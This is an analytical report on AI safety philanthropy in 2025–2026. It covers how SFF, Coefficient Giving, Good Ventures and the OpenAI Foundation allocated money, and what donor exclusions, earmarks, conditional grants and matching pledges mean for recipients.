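Tallinn has published a list of specific subjects he wants SFF to support, which Manifund summarises. Part of it covers efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits on its development, certification of data centres, liability laws, labelling rules, committees with a veto and off-switches. The rest covers helpful uses and safer designs, including AI that assists human thinking, AI in healthcare, "positive moralities", safety specifications and controls built into hardware. Tallinn does not assign weights to these subjects.

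At the broadest level, the money fits the stated priorities. Judging by the 2025 recipients' websites, about $29.4 million, or 86% of the total, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, and the rest went to causes including longevity, fertility and forecasting. Because some groups work on several causes, the AI figure could be anywhere from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Counting only the AI part of this money would barely change the field's concentration figures, raising Coefficient's 2025 share from 72% to 73%.

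The finer priorities are much harder to test, because almost every SFF grant is for general support, so the purpose column doesn't show whether a group is working on speed limits or something else. A crude alternative is to count recipients with policy, governance or law in their names. In 2025, nine such groups, including the AI Policy Institute and the Stichting Legal Safety Lab, received a total of $5.7 million, or 16.5%.

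That figure leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI and whose grant would raise the share to 21%. It also includes university groups that study how to govern AI without necessarily wanting to restrict it, which inflates the share. For "positive moralities", three recipients look relevant: the Meaning Alignment Institute, Compassion in Machine Learning and EthicsNet Creed.Space. Their grants total $312,000, less than 1% of the round.

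The list didn't specify how much each item should get, so a low share for one item isn't a failure. The dates are also a problem, since Manifund's summary is from November 2026 and the grants are from 2025. A proper test would use the version of the list that evaluators saw in 2026, sort that year's 115 grants by subject and compare them with the 88 from 2025. Even then, Moskovitz or the evaluators, rather than Tallinn's list, might have caused any rise in policy grants. The 2025 grants are consistent with Tallinn's priorities, but almost any set of grants to AI safety groups would be.

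### Announcements without visible grants

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gave a clear total but no list of grants to compare it with. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, "to be shared publicly soon". Its home page on 1 October showed six news items since mid-August, none about these grants, and Manifund still found no list on 1 November.

The OpenAI Foundation was quicker to identify recipients in other areas. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), published on 1 October, announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits and links to a list of them. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), published two weeks earlier, announces more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets and describes several of the projects. So the foundation has no general policy of keeping its recipients secret.

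The delay may simply be due to a small staff. Manifund found only three publicly named people on the AI resilience team, which the foundation called "still small" in August. Grants for defence against biological or cyber attacks might also need more checks, or more discretion, than grants to local arts groups. Even if every grant were listed, not all of the $130 million would count as AI safety funding, because the programme also covers other work.

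Later news covers only the OpenAI Foundation as a whole. In December the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing and recent grants (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By the time of the report, it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

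The approved total had been just over $750 million in late September, so the foundation had approved up to $250 million more in about two months. The report gives no figure for the resilience grants, which could be part of that increase, part of the earlier total, or still unfinished. If approved agreements count, the foundation appears to be ahead of schedule on its wider plan, announced in June, to invest more than $1 billion within a year. That makes it more likely that the resilience grants will be paid, but it doesn't show that any recipient has received the money.

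Other funders have also missed their dates. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety research in May 2026 and was due to decide on them that summer. By 1 November it had announced no winners, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations around 23 October and had published none by 1 November. That day, however, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets said the round's funders had decided to grant it $275,000. A funder may therefore have made decisions even if it hasn't published a list, so recipients' announcements are worth checking too. For the OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants could appear there before they appear on the official list.

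The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this "seems to have not materialized" and that the statement is no longer on the fund's website. At $20 million a year, the fund would have ranked fifth in Manifund's table for 2025, behind Macroscopic and ahead of AISTOF.

Manifund reasonably hedges with "seems", since removing a web page doesn't cancel a grant, and the fund could have made some AI grants that Manifund didn't find. The fund's annual tax returns would be the way to check. Still, a recipient who had planned around $20 million a year would have had nothing to rely on, and an outsider who didn't save the page would now struggle to establish what the fund had promised.

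| Case | Statement | Money before | Money after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical research | Returns to technical work are rising, in its review of 2024; no target | $28m of technical grants counted by October 2024, within $168m for technical work, security and fieldbuilding that year | $351m for the three together in 2025 and over $1bn expected in 2026, with at least $240m of that for technical research | Money followed late, then fast; the technical share probably rose |
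| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | About $40m over five months, with 8 of 21 areas preferred; early 2025 | Grants not sorted into the 21 areas | Grants not sorted into the 21 areas | No verdict by area until someone sorts the grants |
| SFF, 2025 round | $10–20m in all, $2–4m from Freedom evaluators | $19.4m and $3.4m in 2024 | $34.33m and $13.99m recommended | Both far above the estimate, with one funder |
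| SFF, 2026 main round | $14–28m in all, $2–4m from Freedom evaluators | $34.33m and $13.99m in 2025 | $63.13m and $31.22m recommended | Growth came from a second funder; the Freedom share moved away from the estimate |
| Jaan Tallinn's list of subjects | Restrictions on AI and helpful uses of it; no weights | Earlier grants not sorted by subject | 86% of the 2025 round for AI | Consistent, but too broad to test |
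| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130m being finalised; June 2026 | None visible | No list by 1 November; no separate figure in December reports | Unresolved |
| Navigation Fund | $20m a year for AI safety; statement since removed | None visible | None visible | Apparently not carried out |

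## Donors' preferences and what they rule out

The Navigation Fund announced money for AI safety that outsiders can't find in its grants. Grant records are even less useful for identifying projects that a grantmaker's staff liked, and that fit the published priorities, but that they dropped because the donor wouldn't fund them. The best evidence of such decisions comes from 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work and Moskovitz answered questions about it online.

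### The 2024 withdrawal

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. Those sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere. Good Ventures said that it, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), had made the decision. It told the affected recipients that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

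The stated reason was that Good Ventures' leaders had limited time. The foundation had added many areas within a couple of years, and each took time and energy to engage with. Its leaders wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly.

A cut that is small for a donor can be very large for a recipient. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Five percent of that would be about $30 million, close to SFF's whole 2025 round. AI safety groups lost only part of the actual sum, whatever it was, because the exits also covered work on animals.

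Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes it was leaving, which made its exclusions hard to check. Recipients and other observers soon identified some of them, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed insects and shrimp. Open Philanthropy's staff had also wanted to explore research on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences and therefore matter morally), but Good Ventures declined to fund it.

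### Why Moskovitz wanted fewer areas

Moskovitz wrote that nearly every area he funds takes some of his energy, and that an area he doubts takes more. The couple's national political work, for example, made him anxious about retaliation, but he believed in it and accepted that. By contrast, he had thought for a long time about helping insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and remained unconvinced. The sums involved were small, but the number of such areas was growing, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about them take over.

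He also felt responsible for what his money paid for. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, adding that he no longer wanted to find out he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

If a donor with these concerns gives a large sum to an independent organisation and lets it choose the grants, he gives up the decisions but is still blamed for them. Moskovitz once proposed this arrangement himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, yet many people in the city associated him with Boudin even after he published a clarification.

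People disagree about how much of this was about reputation. Moskovitz at first agreed with a critic that the excluded work could cause reputational and other harm, and said this harm fell on the wider movement as well as on him and Tuna. Research on digital minds, for example, might make people think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew the reply because he thought readers had taken it to be only about public relations. He repeatedly brings up attention and conviction in his other comments, which supports a broader explanation, but concern about what other people would think is plainly part of it.

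He said he excluded whole categories because he had first tried refusing individual grants and found that his impressions when a grant came up didn't predict well enough which ones he would regret. This limits what a grantmaker can do for such a donor. If neither the donor nor the staff can tell in advance which project will cause trouble, a good project may go unfunded because it resembles a bad one.

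Moskovitz argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came mainly from its lack of other donors. He offered to leave its board, where he didn't have a controlling vote, and said he would welcome other funders for work he had declined. He is right that a refusal matters much less when staff can take the project to another donor. But resigning from the board would have changed little while he and Tuna supplied most of the money.

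### Who lost support, and who replaced it

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains a conference venue called Lighthaven and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Lightcone had started losing support before the 2024 announcement, so the decision announced then can't account for everything it lost. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and exploratory new projects.

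After the announcement, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy apparently could no longer fund Lightcone at all, although Good Ventures hadn't left AI safety. He said the policy was more like a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of causes. In a podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), Habryka dated the change to mid-2023 or early 2024 and attributed it to Moskovitz's growing concern about his reputation. Habryka had lost funding, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Moskovitz accepted that his exclusions had been broad and had discouraged some people. The two disagreed more about Moskovitz's motives than about what had happened.

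Open Philanthropy's two grants came to about $1.5 million a year. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone in 2025, so Tallinn's money could replace most of a year's support from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone also asked the public for about $3 million to run LessWrong and Lighthaven for another year, and had raised $1.6 million at one count.

Replacement funding was less secure for work on animals. The Navigation Fund committed to supporting Rethink Priorities' insect welfare research through 2026. A few months after the withdrawal, the group said its projects on wild animals and other invertebrates had no secure replacement funding. It had raised some money for research on digital sentience, but had no long-term commitments. Good Ventures had hoped that other donors would take over some of the work it stopped funding, but they only partly did so for these projects.

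The withdrawal gave Open Philanthropy another reason to seek other donors. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote of a "major change in our direction" as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders had planned. Finding enough good grants for one donor was no longer the main problem, so staff could spend more time finding donors for projects that Good Ventures wouldn't support.

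### Funding gaps by political leaning

In its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that some conservative groups, for example, could do influential and helpful work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures".

Such a group might be a poor fit because the donor doesn't want to support it, or because the donor's money would damage it. Coefficient described the second problem too. Right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are identifiably right of centre, and groups working on European policy from identifiably European ones. A legislator may discount a think tank's advice after learning who pays for it. Routing the money through another organisation might satisfy a donor who only wants distance from the group, but it wouldn't help a think tank whose opponents could trace the money, and the secrecy could make matters worse.

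Coefficient therefore usually advises other donors on AI safety grants they make in their own names, instead of pooling their money in a central fund. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to the field. It wrote that it could typically offer them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last and least valuable ones Good Ventures makes.

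That range gives a rough idea of how much the limits on Good Ventures' money reduce its impact. A donor who could fund anything would move money from the weaker grants to the better ones until the difference disappeared. But the estimate reflects more than the donor's preferences, because it also includes groups for which a dollar from Good Ventures really is worth less and gaps that Coefficient's staff had missed. Coefficient was also trying to attract donors, so it had an incentive to describe the opportunities generously.

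An evaluator in SFF's 2024 round produced a similar estimate from the applicants' side. He guessed that groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and estimated that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one for other applicants. He was also encouraging people to donate. Neither estimate measures how much funding conservative policy groups in particular were missing.

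### Rules about where the money comes from

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund. It also says that no single donor dominates its funding. A European group funded by Astralis can truthfully say that no AI company paid for its work, but it may not be able to name the people who did.

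Astralis's rule against taking money from people at the major AI companies will probably cost it more in future, because employees of AI companies are expected to supply much of the coming increase in donations. The Alignment Project, by contrast, took money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The right choice depends on the kind of work. Funding from OpenAI wouldn't make a mathematical proof less valid, but it would make a report recommending how to regulate OpenAI much less persuasive.

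Moskovitz and Tuna have a similar problem, because they invested in Anthropic in 2021 and also fund groups that try to influence AI policy. Forbes India estimated their stake at $500 million in November 2025. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The move removed their personal gain, but their philanthropy still has more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, and the groups they fund may benefit. A critic could say that grants for AI policy come from people whose charitable budget depends partly on an AI company's success.

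Coefficient has adopted a stricter rule for its own investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient will normally donate any shares it receives to the foundation immediately, so by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. By the end of 2027, according to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

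Any profit will pay for mosquito nets. If Coefficient invests $20 million in an AI safety company and later sells the shares for $60 million, all $60 million will go to fighting malaria. AI safety benefits from whatever the company achieves, but none of the money funds more safety grants. This leaves the field with less money, but it also makes the promise of independence believable.

Coefficient could still gain from the shares, though less directly. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest grant to the charity in August 2026. If the shares became very valuable, Coefficient might reduce its grants to the charity and use the money elsewhere. The charity says the gift won't produce cash for some time and that it needs donations as much as before. The rule also applies only "by default", so outsiders should ask Coefficient to disclose any exceptions.

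### Moskovitz's new channels

Good Ventures had begun to loosen its preferences by 1 October 2025, the day before Coefficient's appeal appeared. Berger said that day that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. He added that this wasn't a huge change in practice, since Coefficient now worked with more donors.

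In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. He also agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, rising to $10 million over the first year if it went well. He was therefore willing, two years after the withdrawal, to pay for a service run by Habryka, one of its best-known critics, whose organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's support. The platform charges funders a standard fee of 3% ($150,000 on $5 million), though large funders pay less.

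This doesn't show that he had come to like everything he once excluded. Both systems let a funder decide how far to trust each evaluator, and Lightcone Commons also lets him pick projects himself and rule out kinds he won't fund. He can review his final list of grants before committing to it. These controls give him the "agency" he asked for in 2024, and a second large funder shares the responsibility.

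When several funders take part, one funder's refusal can also shift a project's cost to the others. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka explains that funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn brings a budget of $10 million, Moskovitz brings one of $5 million, and both would give a project up to $90,000. Tallinn pays $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Moskovitz refuses, Tallinn pays the whole $90,000 and has $30,000 less for other projects. The project gets the same amount either way, because no funder can block another's grant. By contrast, a project at Coefficient that Good Ventures refuses gets nothing unless staff find another donor.

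Moskovitz's new funding channels remain small. His money for SFF's main round and the first round of Lightcone Commons equals about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Telling whether his preferences changed, or only his methods, would require knowing which SFF grants his money paid for and whether any went to work that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

His case does show that a donor's preferences can change in either direction within two years, which is shorter than many multi-year grants. A founder who gave up on a topic in 2024 because the largest donor had stopped funding it might have found him willing to fund it again by late 2025. Before he withdrew, a founder who relied on his support could have lost it with little warning.

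### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's disputes

Recommendations from SFF's evaluators weren't always followed in 2026 either, although the evaluators are supposed to be more independent of the donor than Coefficient's staff. The Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, declined to take some recommended applications forward. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in September that the round had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

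The round was also overloaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that they had more than 200 applications left to consider after a first filter, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Overload doesn't explain why the company stopped applications that evaluators had already chosen, though it could explain delays.

The company has since stated two limits. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The first limit is easy for applicants to understand, but the second is much vaguer, because almost any effective campaign to restrict AI will anger somebody, and the company has to predict how the public will react.

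The company consulted a new panel of outside organisations on grants whose benefits and harms were in serious dispute. Nine took part by invitation, and Manifund names four of them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company asked them to review 30–35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. That number is equivalent to over a quarter of the 115 grants the round eventually recommended, though some of the grants reviewed may not have been recommended.

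The company says the panel had no decision-making power and that earlier messages were wrong to say it could approve or veto grants. Even non-binding advice can determine the outcome when a grant is already in doubt. Panel members may also compete with the applicants they review. FAR.AI, for example, was one of SFF's ten largest recipients in 2025. Publishing the other five names, and saying when members must stay out of a discussion, would help outsiders judge how serious this problem is.

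On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. SFF said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its stated objection was to these statements, not to the quality of his research. He had already received a Speculation Grant, and the funders refused to pay the rest.

It isn't clear that Moskovitz prompted these refusals, though he had just joined the round and had complained in 2024 about paying for other people's platforms. The company set the limits on violent and inflammatory messages, and Manifund doesn't say that he asked for them. In its statement on Wentworth, SFF refers to "the Funders" together, which includes Tallinn.

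Lightcone Commons has different rules for both situations. Habryka may refuse to handle a grant through his own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly. Once a round is final, funders have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds. A funder who learned something disturbing about a recipient could still back out, but would apparently lose access to the platform.

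### Refusing a grant and saying so

Donors have a good case for being allowed to refuse grants. Moskovitz bears the blame for what he funds, and no applicant has a right to his money. Reluctant donors are also unreliable, so an organisation may be better off with a smaller grant from someone who believes in its work. If critics treated every refusal as a betrayal, other wealthy people might reasonably decide to stay out of the field.

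The same refusal does more harm when it comes from the source of about half the field's money, because a rejected applicant can't go to another funder of similar size. A whole line of research may shrink because two people, Moskovitz and Tuna, aren't convinced by it. That is a reason to want more large donors, but not a strong reason to make these two fund work they don't believe in, which would probably only lead them to give less.

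Applicants can't tell from a funder's public priorities what its donor has ruled out. Someone who read in 2024 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded AI safety could not have known that Lightcone's kind of AI safety work was excluded. An applicant can easily spend 20 hours on an investigation, and a founder may spend months designing an organisation for a funder who will never support it. Other donors can be misled too. If Coefficient gives nothing to a topic, they may conclude that its staff think the topic is worthless, when the staff might have been eager to fund it.

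Moskovitz had a reason to say little, since people argued with him about every boundary he described. Naming the rejected groups could also harm them, because readers would assume they had done something wrong. A funder can avoid most of that harm by naming categories instead of organisations, as Astralis does for the money it refuses. Coefficient did some of this when it mentioned conservative policy groups, but in an article for donors, where applicants would be unlikely to look.

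## Earmarks, conditions and limits on one funder's share

A donor who likes only part of an organisation's work can earmark a grant for that part. But the earmark may not change what the organisation does, because the organisation can often move its other money to the rest of its work.

### When an earmark changes the work

Suppose a research group has $10 million that it can spend on anything, and plans to put $4 million into topic A and $6 million into topic B. A funder who cares only about A gives it another $2 million for A. The group spends that money on A and moves $2 million of its own money from A to B. It now spends $4 million on A, as planned, and $8 million on B. The funder has recorded a $2 million grant for A, and the group has broken no rule, but work on A hasn't grown.

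Economists call money fungible when a recipient can swap it for other money in this way. Foreign aid has the same problem. If a donor pays for a school that a government would have built anyway, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government buys with the savings.

An earmark binds only to the extent that it exceeds what the group would have spent on the topic anyway. If the group sticks to its plan of $4 million for A, a $6 million earmark forces it to spend $2 million more. A richer group may want to do more of everything, though. If this one always puts 40% of its budget into A, then with $6 million of extra general support it would spend $6.4 million on A, so the $6 million earmark still changes nothing. For a group with free money F that would put a fraction a of its budget into the topic, an earmarked grant g binds only when

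g > aF / (1 − a)

Here that threshold is about $6.7 million.

Earmarks from several funders can bind together even when none would bind alone. If three funders each give this group $3 million for A, it must spend $9 million on A when it would have chosen to spend $7.6 million. A group that gets most of its income this way has little unrestricted money to shift between projects, so its funders in effect jointly decide its plan, perhaps without having spoken to each other.

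In February 2025 Open Philanthropy listed $2,995,207 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a separate $441,613 for growing the field of AI governance. The earmark may have made no difference. If GovAI already planned to spend at least $441,613 on growing the field, a single general grant of about $3.4 million would have had the same effect.

A new organisation has no other money to move, so an earmark can fully determine what it does. The same is largely true of a new programme inside an old institution. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million over four years for the University of Oxford to create a technical AI governance programme. Oxford presumably would not have spent that much of its own money on such a programme, so most of the grant probably paid for extra work. Universities generally find it hard to offset an earmark by moving other money,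 because the professor who wins the grant doesn't control the rest of the university's budget.

An earmark for a group's only project makes no difference until the group wants to change course. If the group decides after a year that its approach is failing, it can spend general support on a new idea straight away, but it has to ask the funder before spending earmarked money that way.

Even an established group may leave its own money in topic A, because it wants the funder to renew the grant or because it has hired specialists who can't work on B. An outsider can check whether the group moved its own money by comparing its total spending on A before and after the grant. A report on how the group spent the grant would look the same either way. The possibility of such shifts also limits the responsiveness test described earlier, since a funder can make exactly the earmarked grants it announced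 while the amount of work on the topic barely changes.

### How many grants are general support

Three public lists give a rough idea of how often AI safety grants are general support. The count below includes every grant on each list, and treats a grant as general support only if it is described that way in its title or stated purpose, with no project or team named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants are from the 2025 round, about 86% of which went to AI. Open Philanthropy's list of 25 grants is undated, but the titles suggest early 2025. The ten oldest grants come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*.

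| List | Grants | General support | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2025 round | 88 | 48 | 55% | 60% |
| Open Philanthropy, about early 2025 | 25 | 3 | 12% | 31% |
| Good Ventures, July–October 2024 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 52% |

SFF's real figure is higher, because its other 40 grants are for "general support of" a named project or team, and most of those are whole projects with a fiscal sponsor. Only eight grants clearly went to one part of a larger organisation: two programmes of the Agent Foundations Field Network, two teams at Rethink Priorities, a centre at RAND, and groups at Cornell, Oxford and Toronto. Those eight grants total $2.0 million, so about 94% of SFF's money went to recipients that could spend it on any of their work.

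The other two lists cover the same funder's grants, since Open Philanthropy recommended the grants that Good Ventures paid for. Five of the 35 grants on these lists were for general support, and they made up 37% of the $39 million total. Over a third of that general support was a single $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, so the percentage could easily have been much lower.

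Grants to universities account for much of the difference between the two funders. Universities received seven of the 25 grants on Open Philanthropy's list and at least 41% of the money, none of it as general support. A foundation would be very unlikely to give a university unrestricted money. When universities are left out, general support rises to 53% of the remaining money.

Some of the remaining labels also make grants look more restrictive than they are. Timaeus received $1.6 million for "operating expenses", and Global Shield received $2.3 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, a purpose that may well cover nearly everything it does. Applicants also influence the label, because the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed general support as one type of proposal, alongside research projects and training programmes. The lists therefore don't show that Coefficient tightly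 controls its recipients, though they are too small and too old to describe its much larger grants of 2026.

### Resolution's conditional $52 million

A funder can also make part of a grant depend on what happens after it approves the money. Coefficient did this with its grant to Resolution, the largest announced grant in AI safety. Pirate Wires reported the full amount in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (10 July 2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Almost a third of the grant may therefore never reach Resolution.

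The condition solves a practical problem for the funder. Resolution began in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, so neither side knew how many good researchers would join or how much computing they would use. A smaller grant would have left Resolution short if hiring went well, while an unconditional $160 million might have gone unspent if hiring went badly. Coefficient has also been encouraging its recipients to plan bigger budgets for computing and salaries.

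Both conditions concern what Resolution needs to do its research, and neither requires the research to succeed. That seems sensible for work whose results may take years, and Resolution says evidence of why alignment is hard would also be a useful result. But a hiring condition could encourage an organisation to recruit too quickly. Resolution hasn't published how many people it must hire, by when, or who decides whether it has met the condition, so outsiders can't estimate how likely it is to get the $52 million.

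Measures of concentration should list the base and the conditional part separately. Counting only the base lowers the combined total for Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI from $298 million to $246 million, or from close to 30% of Coefficient's expected 2026 commitments to about a quarter. The total for the technical research grants that Coefficient announced in 2026 falls from at least $240 million to $188 million. This is still more than six times the amount counted for 2024, so the earlier conclusion that technical research gained a great deal of money still holds.

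The base also includes a small budget for regranting. Resolution plans to use it for alignment research elsewhere and for shared services that it relies on. Some researchers will therefore receive Coefficient's money through grants made by Resolution.

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution wants to raise money from several sources once it has shown results, but matching Coefficient's current support would be difficult. To reduce Coefficient's share to half while keeping the full $160 million, Resolution would need another $160 million from others, slightly more than all the other funders in Manifund's table combined gave to the whole field in 2025.

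### Why an outside dollar can make room for another

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top recipients want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. It says this can create "implicit 'matches'", in which each dollar from another donor lets the recipient accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

The arithmetic is simple. If the large funder gives F, everyone else gives O, and the recipient lets the large funder supply at most a fraction r of the total, then F can be at most r(F + O). Rearranging gives

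F ≤ O × r / (1 − r)

Each outside dollar therefore lets the large funder give up to r/(1 − r) dollars. That is $1 at a limit of 50%, about $0.67 at 40%, and about $0.33 at 25%. A "minority" is less than half, so Coefficient's figure of about $1 is the most such a limit can allow.

An outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give more only if it wants to and the recipient has already reached the limit on Good Ventures' share. Coefficient doesn't say how many recipients are in that position, and some large ones evidently aren't. Resolution currently has no such limit. FAR.AI looks nearly as dependent on Coefficient, although *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also names Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. The $28.7 million that Longterm Wiki lists from Coefficient would be as much as 96% of $30 million.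 An organisation may want each funder to provide less than half of its funding long before it is able to insist on that.

An implicit match is also worth less than it sounds, because Good Ventures would probably have given its dollar to another AI safety group. The benefit is only the difference between what that dollar does at the two places. Let a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant be worth 1, and a dollar at the recipient with the limit be worth v. An outside dollar is then worth

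v + (v − 1) × r / (1 − r)

If the recipient is no better than the marginal grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. If v is 1.5 and the limit is 50%, the outside dollar is worth 1.5 + 0.5, or 2. Adding the two dollars together would also give 2 when v is 1, but that assumes Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have done no good.

Coefficient claims a 2–5 times advantage for outside donors. Under this formula, with a 50% limit, the match alone accounts for the bottom of that range if the recipient is 1.5 times as good as a marginal grant, and the top if the recipient is three times as good. A 40% limit raises those requirements to 1.6 and 3.4 times. Recipients that good can exist because the limit stops Good Ventures from giving them more, but it is hard to believe there are enough of them to make 5 a typical figure.

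Coefficient also cites how small the field's funding is compared with the risks, but this doesn't support the ratio. If AI safety as a whole needs more money, Good Ventures' marginal grants are more valuable too, so that need gives outside donors no special advantage.

Groups that Good Ventures won't fund better explain high multiples. The SFF evaluator's estimate of 1.5 to 3 for these groups fits the lower half of Coefficient's range. The advantage shrinks as Good Ventures relaxes its exclusions, but Coefficient's budget has grown so quickly since it made the claim that its marginal grants may have become weaker, which would increase the advantage.

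Coefficient gives no calculation for the 2–5 range and doesn't list the grants behind it. A multiple of about 2 seems plausible for a donor who supports a strong group at its limit or an excluded one, but a multiple near 5 needs evidence about the particular grant. Outsiders could test the implicit matches by checking whether Good Ventures increased its grants to a recipient soon after other donors did. Even a clear pattern might not be evidence of matching, since several funders may give more at the same time because the recipient has done something impressive.

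### Formal matching

Coefficient occasionally offers an explicit match as well. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and promised to match the think tank's other fundraising 1:1 up to another £3 million. If the centre raised £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would still provide 70% of the £10 million total, because its first £4 million didn't depend on other fundraising. The centre would have to raise £7 million elsewhere to bring that share down to half.

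SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to help recipients become less dependent on it. Applicants chose how much SFF's funder would give per outside dollar, anywhere from $0.25 to $4. Of the 29 recipients with pledges, 22 chose $1. To claim the full $8.83 million in pledges, recipients would need to raise about $15.4 million in outside donations. Four recipients that chose $0.25 would need to raise $9.1 million of that: GovAI, FAR.AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project.

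A matching pledge can greatly reduce a recipient's dependence on one funder. Good Ventures gave Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, $1.84 million in general support in May 2025 (*Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*). SFF then recommended $1.13 million, of which $928,000 was a 1:1 matching pledge. Without the pledge, Good Ventures would have supplied 90% of the money from the two funders. If Palisade raised $928,000 from new donors and claimed the whole pledge, Good Ventures' share of the total, including the new donations, would fall to 47%.

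But the matched donations don't have to be new. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows them to come from a large foundation that promised the money before SFF announced its pledge, as long as the foundation pays afterwards. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. Unless FAR.AI excluded Coefficient as a source or received the money too early, a single year's share of its Coefficient grant would more than cover that, and the pledge would have attracted no new donor.

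SFF bars donations that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the same round. Moskovitz became a funder in 2026, so money from Good Ventures presumably can't count towards pledges in that round. If SFF applies the rule this way, recipients will have to raise the money that counts towards those pledges from donors other than the field's largest.

### More funders, but larger favourites

Matching favours organisations that are already good at raising money. Survival and Flourishing Fund software gives extra weight to applicants who accept a matching pledge, based on how much good the outside donations would do and how much of the pledge the applicant will probably claim. For example, evaluators might value a group's first $100,000 at 100 points and its next $100,000 at 60. If the group's whole grant is a $100,000 pledge to match donations 1:1, and it is certain to claim all of it, the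 total is 160 points and the software multiplies the group's ratings by 1.6. If the group will probably raise only $50,000, it ends up with $100,000 including the match, which is worth 100 points, and gets no boost.

A limit on one funder's share has a similar effect. Imagine two equally good laboratories that each limit any one funder to 50% of their funding. One has $4 million from other donors and the other has $1 million. A large funder with $5 million to spend would like to give $1 million to the first laboratory and $4 million to the second, so that each has $5 million. The limits allow at most $1 million for the second, so the funder gives the other $4 million to the first. The laboratories end up with $8 million and $2 million.

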